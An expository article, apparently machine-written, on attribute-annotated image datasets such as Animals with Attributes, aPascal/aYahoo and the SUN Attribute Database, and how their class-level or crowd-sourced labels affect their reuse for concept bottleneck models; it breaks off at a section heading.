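# Attribute-annotated image datasets and their reuse as concept benchmarks

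## Attributes, concepts and concept bottleneck models

An attribute-annotated image dataset is a collection of photographs labelled with both the name of what each one shows (zebra, mug, crow) and a list of properties, such as "striped", "has wheel" or "yellow belly". Computer-vision researchers built four widely used ones between 2009 and 2012. Animals with Attributes covers mammals, aPascal/aYahoo covers everyday objects and animals, Caltech-UCSD Birds covers bird species, and the SUN Attribute Database covers scenes such as beaches and shops. Their makers mostly wanted programs that could describe an unfamiliar object, or recognise an animal from a description alone. Years later, other researchers used the same labels to test methods that explain a model's decisions in terms people understand. Some of the labels are poorly suited to this use because of how people made them.

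### What counts as an attribute

Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, a large re-test of recognition methods, define attributes as shared and nameable visual properties of objects. "Shared" means that an attribute, unlike a class name, can apply to several classes, as "striped" applies to both zebras and tigers. An attribute can also vary within a class. Patterson, Xu and colleagues (2014) point out in *The SUN Attribute Database* that one canyon has water in it and another does not, and that a beach can have water too. "Visual" is the loosest word in the definition, since some of the datasets include properties that a camera records only indirectly, such as where an animal lives or what people do in a room.

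An attribute is a statement about the whole object, though it often mentions a part, which has its own location. For example, "has a cone-shaped beak" is an attribute that mentions the beak, which is a part. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, had workers click on the position of each of 15 body parts, including the beak, and separately answer questions about the colour, pattern or shape of those parts.

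Most of what a trained network computes is not nameable. Its internal layers hold thousands of numbers that help to tell classes apart but correspond to no word. *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009), the paper behind aPascal/aYahoo, started with 64 named attributes. These left some cats and dogs with identical descriptions, and a simple classifier given the correct attribute labels told the classes apart with only 74% accuracy. The paper therefore deliberately added unnamed features, in the form of 1,000 "discriminative attributes", each trained on a random split of the data, such as cats and dogs against sheep and horses. They helped to classify images, but they are no use for explaining anything to a person because nobody can say what property any of them picks out.

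A classifier trained on labels for one attribute may learn to detect another that often appears with it. Farhadi and colleagues give the example of a "wheel" classifier trained on cars, buses, trains and motorbikes. Metal surrounds every wheel in those pictures, so the classifier may learn to detect metal, and it would then fail on a wooden carriage. The labels for "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in their Pascal images, against 0.17 in their Yahoo images. Researchers therefore have to test whether a trained classifier responds to the property its label names.

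### Why researchers wanted attributes

Before 2009, most object recognition programs learned each class from labelled examples and could output only the names of those classes. This was a serious limit because the world contains tens of thousands of object classes and labelled image collections existed for very few of them (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009, *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*). At the same conference, Farhadi and colleagues gave the example of a centaur, which a system that maps pictures straight to "horse" or "person" cannot sensibly describe. A system that predicts attributes can at least report a head, a torso and legs. It can also identify unusual features in a member of a familiar class, such as spots on a dog, and can learn "goat" from the description "four-legged, has face, has horns, has fur". Recognising a class from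 its description, without training images of it, is called zero-shot recognition.

The method in its early form has two stages. Researchers train one classifier per attribute on the classes for which they have pictures, so that "striped", learned from tigers, is ready for use on zebras. They then write down each unseen class as a row of attribute values. Given a new photograph x, the program estimates the probability of every attribute and picks the class whose row fits best. In the version that Xian and colleagues trace to Lampert's group, the score of class c is the product, over all M attributes, of

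p(a_m^c | x) / p(a_m^c),

where a_m^c is the value of attribute m in the row for class c. The top of the fraction is the probability of that value given the photograph, and the bottom is how common the value is among the training classes. Dividing by it makes a match on a rare attribute count for more than a match on one that nearly every animal has. Farhadi and colleagues, who used a simpler nearest-match rule, reached 32.5% accuracy on new classes from written descriptions alone, about what a classifier working from their basic image features achieved with eight example pictures per class.

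### Concepts and the bottleneck

In research on explaining models, a concept is a human-understandable property used to explain or structure a model's prediction. In these benchmarks, the concepts are the datasets' attributes. For example, the same column of "black wing" labels is called an attribute in a paper on zero-shot recognition and a concept in a paper on explanation.

A concept-based explanation accounts for a model's output through such properties. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. A useful explanation would be that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if its score for "joint space too narrow" had been low. One way to get such explanations is to fit a probe to a trained model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from the model's internal values. Koh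 and colleagues argue that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. It gives no clear way to change that one concept inside the model, so it is hard to check whether the final prediction depends on it.

Their alternative builds the concepts in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c), and so y = f(g(x)).

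Here x is the image, c is a list of k concept values, and y is the class. A hat marks a prediction where it must be distinguished from a label, as in ĉ. For birds, Koh and colleagues used k = 112 attributes and 200 species, and f was a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species. The term "bottleneck" refers to the fact that f receives information about the image only through c.

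Turning an ordinary image network into such a model takes little work. The developer resizes one layer so that it has exactly k units, one per concept, and adds a training penalty for each unit whose output differs from the concept label. Koh and colleagues tried training g and f separately, training f afterwards on the outputs of g, and training both together by minimising

(error on the class) + λ × (error on the concepts).

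The smaller λ is, the more the predicted concepts can depart from their labels to improve class prediction. Papers on these models therefore report both task accuracy, which is the accuracy of the class predictions, and concept accuracy, which is the share of concept predictions that match the dataset's labels.

Concept bottleneck models revive an earlier design. Koh and colleagues count Lampert's 2009 animal classifier among the forerunners, which were used less once networks trained directly from pixels to class became more accurate. The main difference is that the newer models learn f, the link from attributes to class, from training data, while in Lampert's zero-shot classifier people specify it as a table of descriptions.

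### Intervention

Above all, the bottleneck allows intervention, which means replacing a model's predicted concept values with correct ones at test time to see whether the class prediction improves. Suppose that, for a photograph of a red-winged bird in deep shade, g scores "black wing" high and "red wing" low, so f picks a black-winged species. A person who cannot name the species may still see that the wing is red and correct the wing colour. When f runs again on the corrected values, it may predict a red-winged species instead. This single correction changes several concepts because the dataset stores wing colour as a separate yes/no attribute for each colour.

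In the published bird experiments, Koh and colleagues simulated a birdwatcher's corrections by copying the correct values from the dataset's labels, and only for parts visible in the photograph. An intervention score therefore depends on the labels in two ways, because they are used both to train the model and to correct it.

Two of their comparisons show what intervention depends on. If a network predicts concepts and class side by side, with neither feeding the other, editing the concepts does not change the class prediction. Even with a bottleneck, intervention may not help. On the knee X-rays, the concept values of a model trained with a very small λ matched the true concepts less closely, and substituting the true values made its predicted grades slightly worse. Intervention also changes only the inputs to f, so correcting the "swelling" value can improve the predicted grade even if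 swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

All of this requires a dataset with both concept and class labels for the same images. Training g requires images paired with concepts, training f requires concepts paired with classes, and intervention requires correct concepts for the test images. Most image datasets have only class labels. ImageNet, the standard large dataset, has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, with a single label on each image. Xian and colleagues had to use word statistics for it because no attribute labels covered those classes. Koh and colleagues list the need for annotated concepts as a drawback of their method. They used existing radiologists' readings for knee X-rays and a dataset that was already nine years old for birds.

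### One label per class, or one per image

A zebra stands facing the camera, and its body hides its tail. Should the label for "has tail" be 1?

Animals with Attributes has class-level labels. Each attribute value was assigned once to a whole class and copied to every image of that class, so nobody had to look at the individual images. The values are stored in a class-attribute table, a matrix with one row per class and one column per attribute. If the cell for zebras and tails holds a 1, every zebra photograph is labeled 1 for tails.

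Zebra is also a class in aYahoo, but the answer is different there. The aYahoo labels are image-level, meaning an annotator assigned them by looking at one particular image or object. Farhadi and colleagues define part attributes as visible parts, so an annotator who follows the definition enters 0 for a part that the image does not show. Their system reports such absences, and one of their published examples is a bird flagged as having no tail because the tail is out of view.

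Both labels are correct, because the class-level 1 means that zebras have tails and the image-level 0 means that this photograph does not show one. Image-level labels are not always limited to what is visible, though. For the SUN scenes, Patterson and colleagues told workers to mark a material only if it was present, but to mark a function, such as cooking, if it was likely to happen in that place, even if no one in the picture was doing it.

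The difference between class-level and image-level labels is large for a concept bottleneck model. Suppose g outputs 1 for the hidden tail. This is correct under class-level labels, but the model must have inferred the tail from the stripes, the head or something else associated with zebras. In effect, it has recognised the animal first and then filled in the tail, whereas the model is meant to predict concepts first and use them to predict the class. Under image-level labels the same output is an error, even though the animal has a tail. A reader who sees "has tail: 1" in an explanation will probably assume that the model detected a tail, which can be checked only against the image-level label.

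Class-level labels, however, take much less work to collect than image-level ones. A table of 50 classes by 85 attributes has 4,250 cells, and those cells label every picture in Animals with Attributes, however many there are. Patterson and colleagues gathered more than four million individual judgements for 14,340 scenes. But class-level labels miss variation within a class, such as the spotted dog or the dry canyon, and capturing that variation was one of the reasons for wanting attributes. Image-level labels can also be converted to class-level ones, as Koh and colleagues did with the bird labels by majority vote.

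### The four datasets

The original Animals with Attributes dataset, AwA, came out in 2009 with only features computed from its photographs, because copyright prevented redistribution of the photographs themselves. Other researchers therefore could not run newer networks on the images. In June 2017, ISTA, the Austrian research institute that hosts the data, released AwA2 as a "drop-in replacement" with new, freely licensed photographs (ISTA, 2017). AwA2 keeps the same 50 classes, 85 attributes and class-attribute table.

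The aPascal/aYahoo figure is the number of objects that annotators marked with boxes, and one photograph can contain several. Xian and colleagues count 12,695 objects from Pascal and 2,644 from Yahoo. For SUN, Patterson and colleagues give 707 scene categories in their abstract, but the body of the paper describes 20 images from each of 717 categories, which matches the total. The labellers in three of the rows are workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

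| Dataset | Year | Images | Classes | Attributes | Unit labelled | Labeller | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes (AwA; AwA2) | 2009; 2017 | 30,475; 37,322 | 50 | 85 | Whole class | People in earlier psychology research | Zero-shot recognition |
| aPascal/aYahoo | 2009 | 15,339 objects | 32 (20 + 12) | 64 | One object in a box | Mechanical Turk workers | Describing familiar and unfamiliar objects |
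| Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 2011 | 11,788 | 200 | 312 | One image | Mechanical Turk workers | Telling similar species apart; locating parts |
| SUN Attribute Database | 2012 | 14,340 | 717 | 102 | One image | Mechanical Turk workers, three votes each | Describing scenes beyond their category |

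## Animals with Attributes and labels given to whole classes

The class-attribute table in Animals with Attributes is 18 years older than the dataset. Psychologists collected most of its values to study how people reason about mammals. Participants rated whole species, such as elephants or moles, so the ratings do not describe individual photographs.

### Where the ratings came from

Osherson, Stern and colleagues (1991), in *Default Probability*, studied the probabilities people give when they have no statistics to work from. For example, most people who are told that cows need a certain vitamin can say how likely it is that horses need it too. The paper's model predicts such judgements from the similarity between animals. It computes similarity from the animals' features, so it needs a list of features for every animal. Osherson and colleagues compared the model's predictions with undergraduates'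 judgements about mammals.

Kemp and Tenenbaum (2009), who reused the ratings in their work on reasoning, describe how Osherson's group collected them. Participants rated how strongly they associated each of 85 features, such as "is gray", "is active" and "lives in water", with each of 48 species. The scale started at zero and had no upper limit. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100 and averaged them.

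Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the task slightly differently, as rating whether each animal had each feature. This differs from rating association, because a person may associate elephants strongly with tusks while knowing that many female Asian elephants have none. A high association rating therefore need not mean that every elephant has tusks.

Cow and dolphin, two of the 50 classes in Animals with Attributes, were not among the 48 species in Osherson's original table. Kemp and Tenenbaum added them because they wanted to predict people's answers in some older reasoning experiments, which asked which mammals need biotin and used ten species, including these two. Thirteen members of the MIT community rated the ten mammals on the same 85 features, and Kemp and Tenenbaum combined the results with Osherson's table. These raters compared ten animals instead of 48, which may have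 affected how they used the open-ended scale, but the task was otherwise as close to the original as the researchers could make it.

In *Learning Systems of Concepts with an Infinite Relational Model* (2006), Kemp, Tenenbaum and colleagues analysed a binary copy of the 50-animal version, in which every value is 0 or 1. They used no images. Their other datasets covered kinship terms, biomedical terms and relations between nations, according to a University of Washington note on the data.

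There is good evidence that the table captures what people believe about mammals. Kemp and Tenenbaum used it to build a tree in which animals with similar ratings sit close together. They then used the tree to predict how convincing people would find arguments such as "cows and chimps need biotin, so horses do". Across five sets of arguments, the predictions correlated with people's judgements at between 0.85 and 0.96. This is little evidence of what photographs show, since people can agree that skunks smell even if no photograph shows it.

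Lampert and colleagues then started from Osherson's table and collected photographs to match its 50 classes, whereas most makers of labelled image datasets collect pictures first and ask people to label them. Because the ratings already existed, no rater looked at the photographs. ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the dataset's official page, credits the table to both Osherson's and Kemp's groups.

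Later descriptions can obscure the fact that the attribute labels were given to whole classes. *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2013) describes the dataset as "over 30,000 images of 50 animal classes, annotated with 85 semantic attributes", which a reader could easily take to mean that somebody had annotated each image.

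### From ratings to zeros and ones

The official dataset includes both the averaged ratings and a binary version of the table. Making a table binary means choosing a cut-off and changing every rating above it to 1 and all others to 0.

The MIT lecture notes give a binary row for the elephant, in which 25 features are 1 and the other 60 are 0. The 25 include "gray", "big", "tail" and "tusks", but also "smelly", "timid" and "smart". The table below compares seven entries from this row with average ratings invented for illustration. The cut-off of 20 is also invented.

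| Attribute | Average rating (invented) | Binary value for elephant | What one photograph can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 90 | 1 | Size, if something nearby gives the scale |
| gray | 80 | 1 | Skin colour, unless mud covers it |
| tail | 45 | 1 | The tail, if it is in frame and not behind the body |
| smelly | 25 | 1 | Nothing |
| timid | 22 | 1 | Perhaps a posture, but not a temperament |
| water | 18 | 0 | Water, if the elephant is standing in it |
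| stripes | 0 | 0 | That the skin has no stripes |

In this example, "big" and "timid" get the same label, although the raters associated "big" with elephants about four times as strongly. "Timid" and "water" get opposite labels, although they are only four points apart. The binary labels don't show which values were close to the cut-off, so a model loses as much credit for getting "timid" wrong as for getting "big" wrong.

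The earlier averaging also removed information about how much people agreed. An average of 22 for "timid" could mean that everyone thought elephants slightly timid, or that a few people thought them very timid and the rest not at all.

The choice of cut-off also affects the labels. The University of Washington note records that Kemp's group cut each continuous variable in the nations data at that variable's own mean, but it does not give the rule for the animals. The two obvious candidates, the mean of the whole table and a separate mean for each attribute, can produce different labels. Suppose the whole-table mean is 20 and the mean rating for "tail" across all 50 animals is 50. An elephant rated 45 for "tail" gets a 1 under the first rule and a 0 under the second. Under the second rule, a 1 means "has more of a tail than the average for these animals", but someone reading the label in an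 explanation would take it to mean that the animal has a tail.

The loss of detail also affects zero-shot recognition. Xian and colleagues used the continuous values in their re-test because earlier work had found that binary attributes performed worse.

### Attributes that a photograph cannot show

The 85 attributes are better suited to studying reasoning than to describing what is visible in an image. Lecture slides titled *learning using attributes* reproduce nearly all of them. Eight attributes are colours and three are coat patterns. Sixteen concern habitat or region, such as "desert", "cave" and "oldworld" (native to Africa, Asia or Europe), and eleven concern diet or ways of getting food, such as "plankton", "scavenger" and "stalker". Together, habitat and feeding account for about a third of the vocabulary. The list has no attribute for a trunk, although most people would look for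 that first in a picture of an elephant.

"Smelly" is the clearest example of an attribute that nobody can check against an image. A photograph of a skunk gives no evidence of smell beyond showing that the animal is a skunk. A classifier trained on the "smelly" column can still do better than chance if the smelly animals in the training set look different from the others, but it must then be using visual features such as body shape or black-and-white fur.

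"Fierce" is sometimes visible, as when an animal bares its teeth, but most pictures of tigers show them resting or walking. The label is 1 or 0 for the entire class, whatever the animal is doing. A person who calls a sleeping tiger fierce is relying on what they already know about tigers.

The attribute "arctic" describes where a species lives, so the label is correct even for a polar bear photographed in a zoo. Snow in the background is a good clue to the attribute, and a classifier may learn to detect snow instead. It would then miss the polar bear in the zoo and label a horse in a snowy field as arctic.

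"Tail" is a visible part, so an annotator could in principle check each image for it, but a zebra's body often hides its tail in pictures.

A single column can therefore contain some labels that a model could read from the image and others that it could only infer. The dataset does not mark which are which.

### Direct attribute prediction

These problems were much less serious for zero-shot recognition, the dataset's original purpose. Lampert and colleagues proposed two methods for it. The main one, direct attribute prediction, predicts an image's attributes and then matches them to a row of the table.

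In the standard split, researchers train the 85 attribute classifiers on 40 of the animal classes and test them on the other ten. Every picture of an elephant is a positive example for "gray" and "smelly", because both cells in the elephant's row contain a 1.

Given a photograph x of an unfamiliar animal, each classifier outputs the probability that its attribute is present. The method treats the attributes as independent once the image is known, so the probability of a whole list of values a = (a_1, ..., a_85) is

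p(a | x) = p(a_1 | x) × p(a_2 | x) × ... × p(a_85 | x).

The next step links attributes to classes. The method assumes that a class c always has exactly the values in its row of the table, written a^c. Class-level labels enter the mathematics here, since the assumption leaves no room for a leopard without spots or an elephant without tusks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given its own row is p(c) / p(a^c), and given any other list of values it is zero. Combining this with the classifiers' outputs gives

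p(c | x) = [p(c) / p(a^c)] × p(a_1^c | x) × ... × p(a_85^c | x).

To simplify the calculation, the method treats all ten unseen classes as equally likely beforehand, so p(c) does not affect the comparison. It also estimates p(a^c) as the product of each attribute value's frequency among the training classes. The program then multiplies the ratios p(a_m^c | x) / p(a_m^c) over all attributes and picks the class with the largest product.

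A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are two unseen classes, leopard and hippopotamus, and two attributes, "spots" and "water". The leopard's row is (1, 0) and the hippopotamus's row is (0, 1). Among the training classes, 20% have spots and 30% live in water. For a certain photograph, the classifiers give a probability of 0.7 for spots and 0.4 for water. The scores are

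leopard: (0.7 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.7) = 3.0
hippopotamus: (0.3 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.3) = 0.5

and the program answers "leopard".

Now suppose the leopard is drinking from a river, and the "water" classifier responds to the river with a probability of 0.7. The leopard's score falls to 1.5 and the hippopotamus's rises to about 0.9, so the answer is still "leopard". The "water" prediction is wrong according to the table, though it is reasonable for this photograph. Whether it counts as an error hardly matters for zero-shot recognition, provided that the other attributes outweigh it.

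Lampert and colleagues reached 40.5% accuracy on the ten unseen animals with this method, compared with 10% for guessing. Ordinary classification, which requires training pictures of each class, reached 65.9%. The table therefore provided a lot of useful information about animals the program had no pictures of, though much less than pictures would have provided.

Their second method, indirect attribute prediction, has no attribute classifiers at all. The program first estimates how much the photograph resembles each of the 40 training classes. It then computes the probability of an attribute as

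p(a_m | x) = Σ p(a_m | y_k) × p(y_k | x),

where y_k is the k-th training class and the sum runs over all of them. If a photograph looks 60% like a tiger and 40% like a horse, "stripes" gets a probability of 0.6, because the table has a 1 for tigers and a 0 for horses. The program has looked for tigers and horses but never for stripes. This method reached only 27.8% in the 2009 experiments. It is still a useful reference point, because it shows that a system can output a full list of attribute values by recognising classes and copying from the table.

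### Why class-level labels suited the task

An unseen class has no pictures to annotate, so its description has to come from general knowledge about the class, which a table row can record compactly. Lampert and colleagues wanted people to be able to add a class with as little effort as possible, preferably using common knowledge rather than specialist knowledge. A person can add an animal to the table by answering 85 questions about it, most of which don't require expertise in zoology.

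Attributes that are not visible in an image may also help identify an animal. Lampert and colleagues explicitly allowed descriptions to include geographic information. An "arctic" classifier that actually detects snow and white fur can still help distinguish a seal from a hippopotamus. The test measures only whether the animal is named correctly, so a classifier that detects the wrong thing does not lower the score as long as its output points to the right name.

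Xian and colleagues criticise the two-stage design for training classifiers to predict attributes when the goal is to predict classes. Many later methods skip the separate classifiers and learn a single score for how well an image fits a whole row of the table. With the features and standard split that Xian and colleagues used, one such method reached 78.6% on Animals with Attributes, while direct attribute prediction reached 57.1%. These methods do not have to decide whether any one attribute is present, so errors in individual cells matter even less to their users.

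### The table as a description of each image

Developers who train a concept bottleneck model on these photographs take the concept values from the table. The version on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, loads the images with class-level annotations, according to *Dataset Card for Animals with Attributes v2 (AwA2)*. In PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept-based models, *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.awa2* reads the table's binary file, although it also lists the continuous one among the dataset's files. Copying each class's binary values to all its images in AwA2 produces more than 3.1 million labels.

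Copying the labels to individual images changes their meaning. In the psychologists' table, the 1 for elephants and "group" records an association between elephants and living in groups. When the same 1 is attached to a photograph of one elephant alone on a plain, the model must predict "group" from that picture.

The elephant's row has a 1 for "jungle", so "jungle" is scored as correct even for an elephant in a concrete enclosure. It has a 0 for "water", so "water" is scored as wrong even for an elephant bathing in a river. A model that describes these two pictures accurately loses credit on both, while one that recognises an elephant and repeats the row gets full marks. In zero-shot recognition, the other attributes can compensate for such mismatches, but when researchers report concept accuracy, each mismatch directly affects the score.

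The table also makes intervention awkward, because a person can't tell by looking at an unfamiliar animal that it is smart or comes from the Old World. A birdwatcher can correct a wing colour without knowing the species, but supplying these values usually requires recognising the animal first, and it would then be simpler to give the model the animal's name.

Simulated interventions hide this difficulty because the program can look up "smart" as easily as "gray". Every animal in the dataset also has a unique row, as Lampert's method requires, so replacing all 85 predictions with the table's values gives the model enough information to identify the class exactly. High accuracy after a full intervention therefore shows that the model has learned which row belongs to which animal, not that it can use observations of a photograph.

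Elephants do live in groups, and the table's ratings are still a sensible source for claims about them as a species. When a model trained on the copied labels predicts "group" for an image, we can reasonably take this to mean that it has recognised a kind of animal people associate with groups. Concluding that the image itself shows a group would require labels that record what is visible in each image, which Animals with Attributes does not have. A majority vote over annotations of individual images also produces class-level labels, but annotators made at least some of those annotations by looking at the images.

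### AwA2

The 2009 release contained only features computed from the photographs, so for eight years few outside researchers could have checked whether a labeled attribute, such as a tail, was visible in a given image.

For AwA2, Xian and colleagues collected freely licensed photographs from Flickr, Wikipedia and other public sources in 2016, and made sure that none were in the original collection. Each class has 746 images on average, ranging from 100 for moles to 1,645 for horses. The horse and mole rows of the table each contain 85 values, but the horse row supplies more than 16 times as many image labels. Concept accuracy averaged over images therefore gives correspondingly more weight to what people associate with horses, unless researchers choose a test set that balances the classes.

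Xian and colleagues could replace every photograph without changing any of the attribute values, binary or continuous, because the values describe whole classes, not what is visible in individual pictures.

Results on AwA and AwA2 are similar but not interchangeable, even though every attribute label comes from the same 50 rows. ISTA lists 13 methods tested on both datasets, and recommends a revised split whose test classes were not used to train the feature-extracting network. On that split, direct attribute prediction scores 44.1% on AwA and 46.1% on AwA2. Nine of the 13 methods change by less than three percentage points. SYNC, which builds classifiers for unseen animals by combining ones it has already learned, changes the most, falling from 54.0% to 46.6%.

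## aPascal, aYahoo and the SUN Attribute Database, where each image has its own labels

People labeled aPascal/aYahoo and the SUN Attribute Database by looking at the images, so these labels are a fairer test of whether a model detects what a picture shows than those in Animals with Attributes, which were produced without looking at photographs. The labels also depend on how carefully each person looked, and both datasets relied on crowd workers paid a few cents per task.

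### aPascal and aYahoo

Farhadi and colleagues started with Pascal VOC 2008, a standard collection of photographs with a box around each object. Its 20 classes are people, six kinds of animal, seven kinds of vehicle and six household objects, such as chairs and bottles. Mechanical Turk workers looked at one boxed object at a time and judged which of 64 attributes it had. Most attributes describe shape ("is 3D boxy"), visible parts ("has wheel") or material ("is furry"). The list also includes "occluded" (partly blocked from view), which describes the photograph more than the object.

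Pascal contains more than 5,000 people, while every other class has between 150 and 1,000 objects. About 40% of the aPascal labels therefore describe people, and any score averaged over all the objects depends heavily on how well a model describes people.

The researchers then searched Yahoo for pictures of 12 more classes: wolf, zebra, goat, donkey, monkey, statue, centaur, bag, building, jet ski, carriage and mug. They chose classes that resemble the Pascal ones but combine attributes differently. A wolf looks much like a dog, a centaur has a person's torso on a horse's body, and a carriage can have wheels without metal. A classifier that relies on the attribute pairings common in Pascal should make more mistakes on aYahoo than on aPascal. Farhadi and colleagues distribute aYahoo only as a test set, which preserves this comparison. Their training and test sets for aPascal follow Pascal's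 training and validation sets.

Image-level labels also let researchers compare objects within a class. To train a "wheel" classifier, Farhadi and colleagues first looked for image features that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without them. Because both groups are cars, features that merely identify a car cannot separate them. A class-attribute table cannot support this method because it gives every car the same label.

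The team also tested whether the system could report something unusual about a single object. Of its 752 reports that an expected attribute was missing, such as an aeroplane without a visible wing, the researchers judged 68% correct. Of its 951 reports that an unexpected attribute was present, such as skin on a dining table, they judged 47% correct.

Correct attribute values always identify the class in Animals with Attributes, but in aPascal a simple classifier given the true labels reached only 74% accuracy. So if someone intervenes on an aPascal object by correcting all 64 concepts and the model still names the wrong class, the labels may not contain enough information. A better classifier might exceed 74% with the same labels, since this one treats attributes as independent within each class.

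### How carefully the aPascal workers looked

Farhadi and colleagues checked the labels by comparing annotators with one another. The authors agreed among themselves on 84.3% of labels and the workers on 84.1%, so the workers were about as consistent as the researchers who wrote the list. Authors and workers agreed with each other on 81.4%. The paper doesn't explain how the percentages were calculated or give the share of positive labels, without which it is hard to tell whether 84% is good.

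*The Benefits and Challenges of Collecting Richer Object Annotations*, a follow-up paper by Endres, Farhadi and colleagues, reports 15,980 paid tasks for 15,980 objects, which implies that one worker labelled each object. (The released data has slightly fewer objects, 15,339.) Each task took 42 seconds on average and paid three cents. The team collected 81 attributes and used 64 of them in experiments. Even if workers had considered only those 64, they would have had about two-thirds of a second for each.

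A worker is unlikely to answer 64 separate questions at that speed, and probably glances at the object, marks what stands out and moves on. This fits the report by Endres and colleagues that annotators often missed both obvious attributes, such as a cat being furry, and rare ones, such as a bottle being square. The paper attributes these mistakes to the limits of human attention and suggests showing several images at once and asking about the same attribute in each.

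The team had also screened the aPascal workers loosely. For their next dataset, CORE, they used a stricter qualification test and collected three sets of labels per object, and they estimated that the share of acceptable work rose from 81% to 91%. Even then, few workers read the instructions closely. In a related task, outlining the parts of objects, only about 20% of workers followed the last line of the instructions, which asked them to type a short sentence in the comment box. However, whether they did so turned out to be a poor predictor of whose work was reliable.

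More careful workers would not have removed all the disagreement, because a photograph may not show whether a bottle is glass or clear plastic. Endres and colleagues also mention bat wings, which one person might call furry and another might call skin. Sometimes people understand the word itself differently. Kovashka and Grauman (2015) give the example of "open" shoes, which can be open at the toe, at the heel or at both, so two people can disagree about whether the same shoe is open and both be right. Endres and colleagues recommend an "unsure" checkbox, which helps to identify such cases in a way that a single worker's 0 or 1 cannot.

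### How 6,000 comparisons produced 102 scene attributes

Farhadi's team wrote its own list of attributes. For *SUN Attribute Database* (2012), Patterson and Hays instead asked the public which properties distinguish one scene from another. Patterson and colleagues describe the process in a longer 2014 article.

For the SUN Attribute Database, Mechanical Turk workers first described, in their own words, one typical photograph from each of 707 scene categories. They mostly mentioned materials, surface properties such as "rusty", the layout of the space, the objects in it and what people can do there (its functions or affordances).

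The researchers then needed attributes that tell scenes apart, unlike "contains air", which is true of nearly every scene. They showed workers two groups of photographs and asked what was present in one group but not in the other. Two photographs per group worked best. With only one, workers named incidental details such as a yellow shirt, and with many, there was rarely anything that all the pictures in one group shared and all those in the other lacked. Workers did this task more than 6,000 times.

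The researchers merged near-synonyms in the workers' answers, such as "dirt" and "soil", removed judgements about beauty, and discarded anything mentioned in fewer than 1% of trials. They left out objects, such as cars and chairs, because other researchers had already studied object recognition thoroughly and most SUN scenes had object labels. They also added some layout attributes from earlier research that the workers had not mentioned. The final list has 38 materials, 11 surface properties, 36 functions and 17 attributes of spatial layout.

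More than a third of the vocabulary concerns what people do in a place. A function need only be likely, while other attributes must be present, so an empty classroom can be labelled "studying", but a wooden floor hidden under a carpet should not count as wood.

This rule makes function labels resemble class-level labels, because a worker who recognises a church can mark "praying" without looking for anyone at prayer. Even so, two of the images that a trained classifier most confidently labelled "praying" counted as errors because the annotators had not agreed that the attribute was present. One showed a sacristy, where a church keeps its religious objects, and the other showed a cathedral from a distance. Patterson and colleagues accept that both arguably have the attribute. A concept model that outputs "praying" for an empty chapel is correct under the SUN rule, but the output means that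 people probably pray there, not that the model has detected someone praying.

### One attribute and 48 photographs

The SUN team arranged its labelling task as Endres and colleagues had suggested. Each worker saw a grid of 48 photographs and considered a single attribute, whose definition and example pictures stayed on the screen. The worker clicked on every photograph that had the attribute and could enlarge any photograph in the grid by hovering over it.

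This is much faster than answering 102 questions about each picture, and the worker has to remember only one definition. However, an unclicked photograph counts as a negative whether the worker rejected it or overlooked it.

Workers first had to pass a quiz in which they chose the right definition of an attribute and picked out pictures that had it. The quiz did not stop careless work, so the researchers also flagged workers for review if their average time or number of clicks for an attribute was more than one standard deviation from the average for all workers. They had to compare workers separately for each attribute because a grid for "fire" takes little time and few clicks, while one for "natural light" needs many clicks. They then inspected some of the flagged work by hand, along with a random sample of other work. They paid workers whose answers were clearly wrong but discarded their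 labels. The final dataset omits more than a million early annotations.

Pay rose from three cents per grid to five cents plus a 10% bonus for workers with a good record. After about 800 people had taken part and the whole dataset had one set of labels, the researchers identified 38 workers they trusted. Only these 38 labelled the dataset the second and third times, and nobody judged the same attribute in the same picture twice.

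The SUN Attribute Database collected three votes on each of 102 attributes for 14,340 photographs, or about 4.4 million labels. The 38 trusted workers supplied two-thirds of them, roughly 77,000 each on average. Patterson and colleagues contrast this with the "wisdom of the crowds", in which many independent opinions make up for a lack of skill. Their method probably produced more careful labels, but a few dozen people largely decided what counts as "stressful" or "rugged" in this dataset. If those workers shared an unusual reading of a word, their votes would still agree.

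### What 93% accuracy leaves out

To check the results, the researchers graded about 600 positive and 600 negative labels themselves and found about 93% of each kind reasonable. Only 8% of all the labels are positive, so even a small error rate among the negatives could mean that workers missed a large share of the attributes in the pictures.

The following illustration applies these percentages to 10,000 labels. It assumes that the graders were right and that their samples represent the whole dataset.

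| | Attribute present | Attribute absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker marked it | 744 | 56 | 800 |
| Worker did not mark it | 644 | 8,556 | 9,200 |
| Total | 1,388 | 8,612 | 10,000 |

The workers marked 800 attributes as present, and 744 of those marks (93%) were right. They left 9,200 unmarked, of which 644 (7%) should have been marked. They therefore missed 644 of the 1,388 attributes that were present, or about 46%.

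There are so many negative labels that even a small error rate among them can produce almost as many missed attributes as there are correct positives. The graders measured how often a given label was right, which differs from recall, or how often workers found an attribute that was there.

The 46% is a rough estimate. With a sample of 600, the true accuracy of the negative labels could easily be 91% or 95%, which would make the share of missed attributes 53% or 38%. Some of the misses may also be borderline cases. Still, the calculation gives a reason to doubt that positive labels are rare only because of the scenes themselves, since in this illustration the true share of positives is 14%, not 8%. Patterson and colleagues attribute the rarity entirely to the scenes, because a few attributes, such as "natural", are very common and most, such as "wire", are rare. That is surely part of the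 explanation.

The same researchers paid more attention to recall when they later built a dataset of object attributes. *COCO Attributes* (Patterson and Hays, 2016) required workers to find 90% of the attributes in a qualifying quiz before they could start.

### Counting three votes

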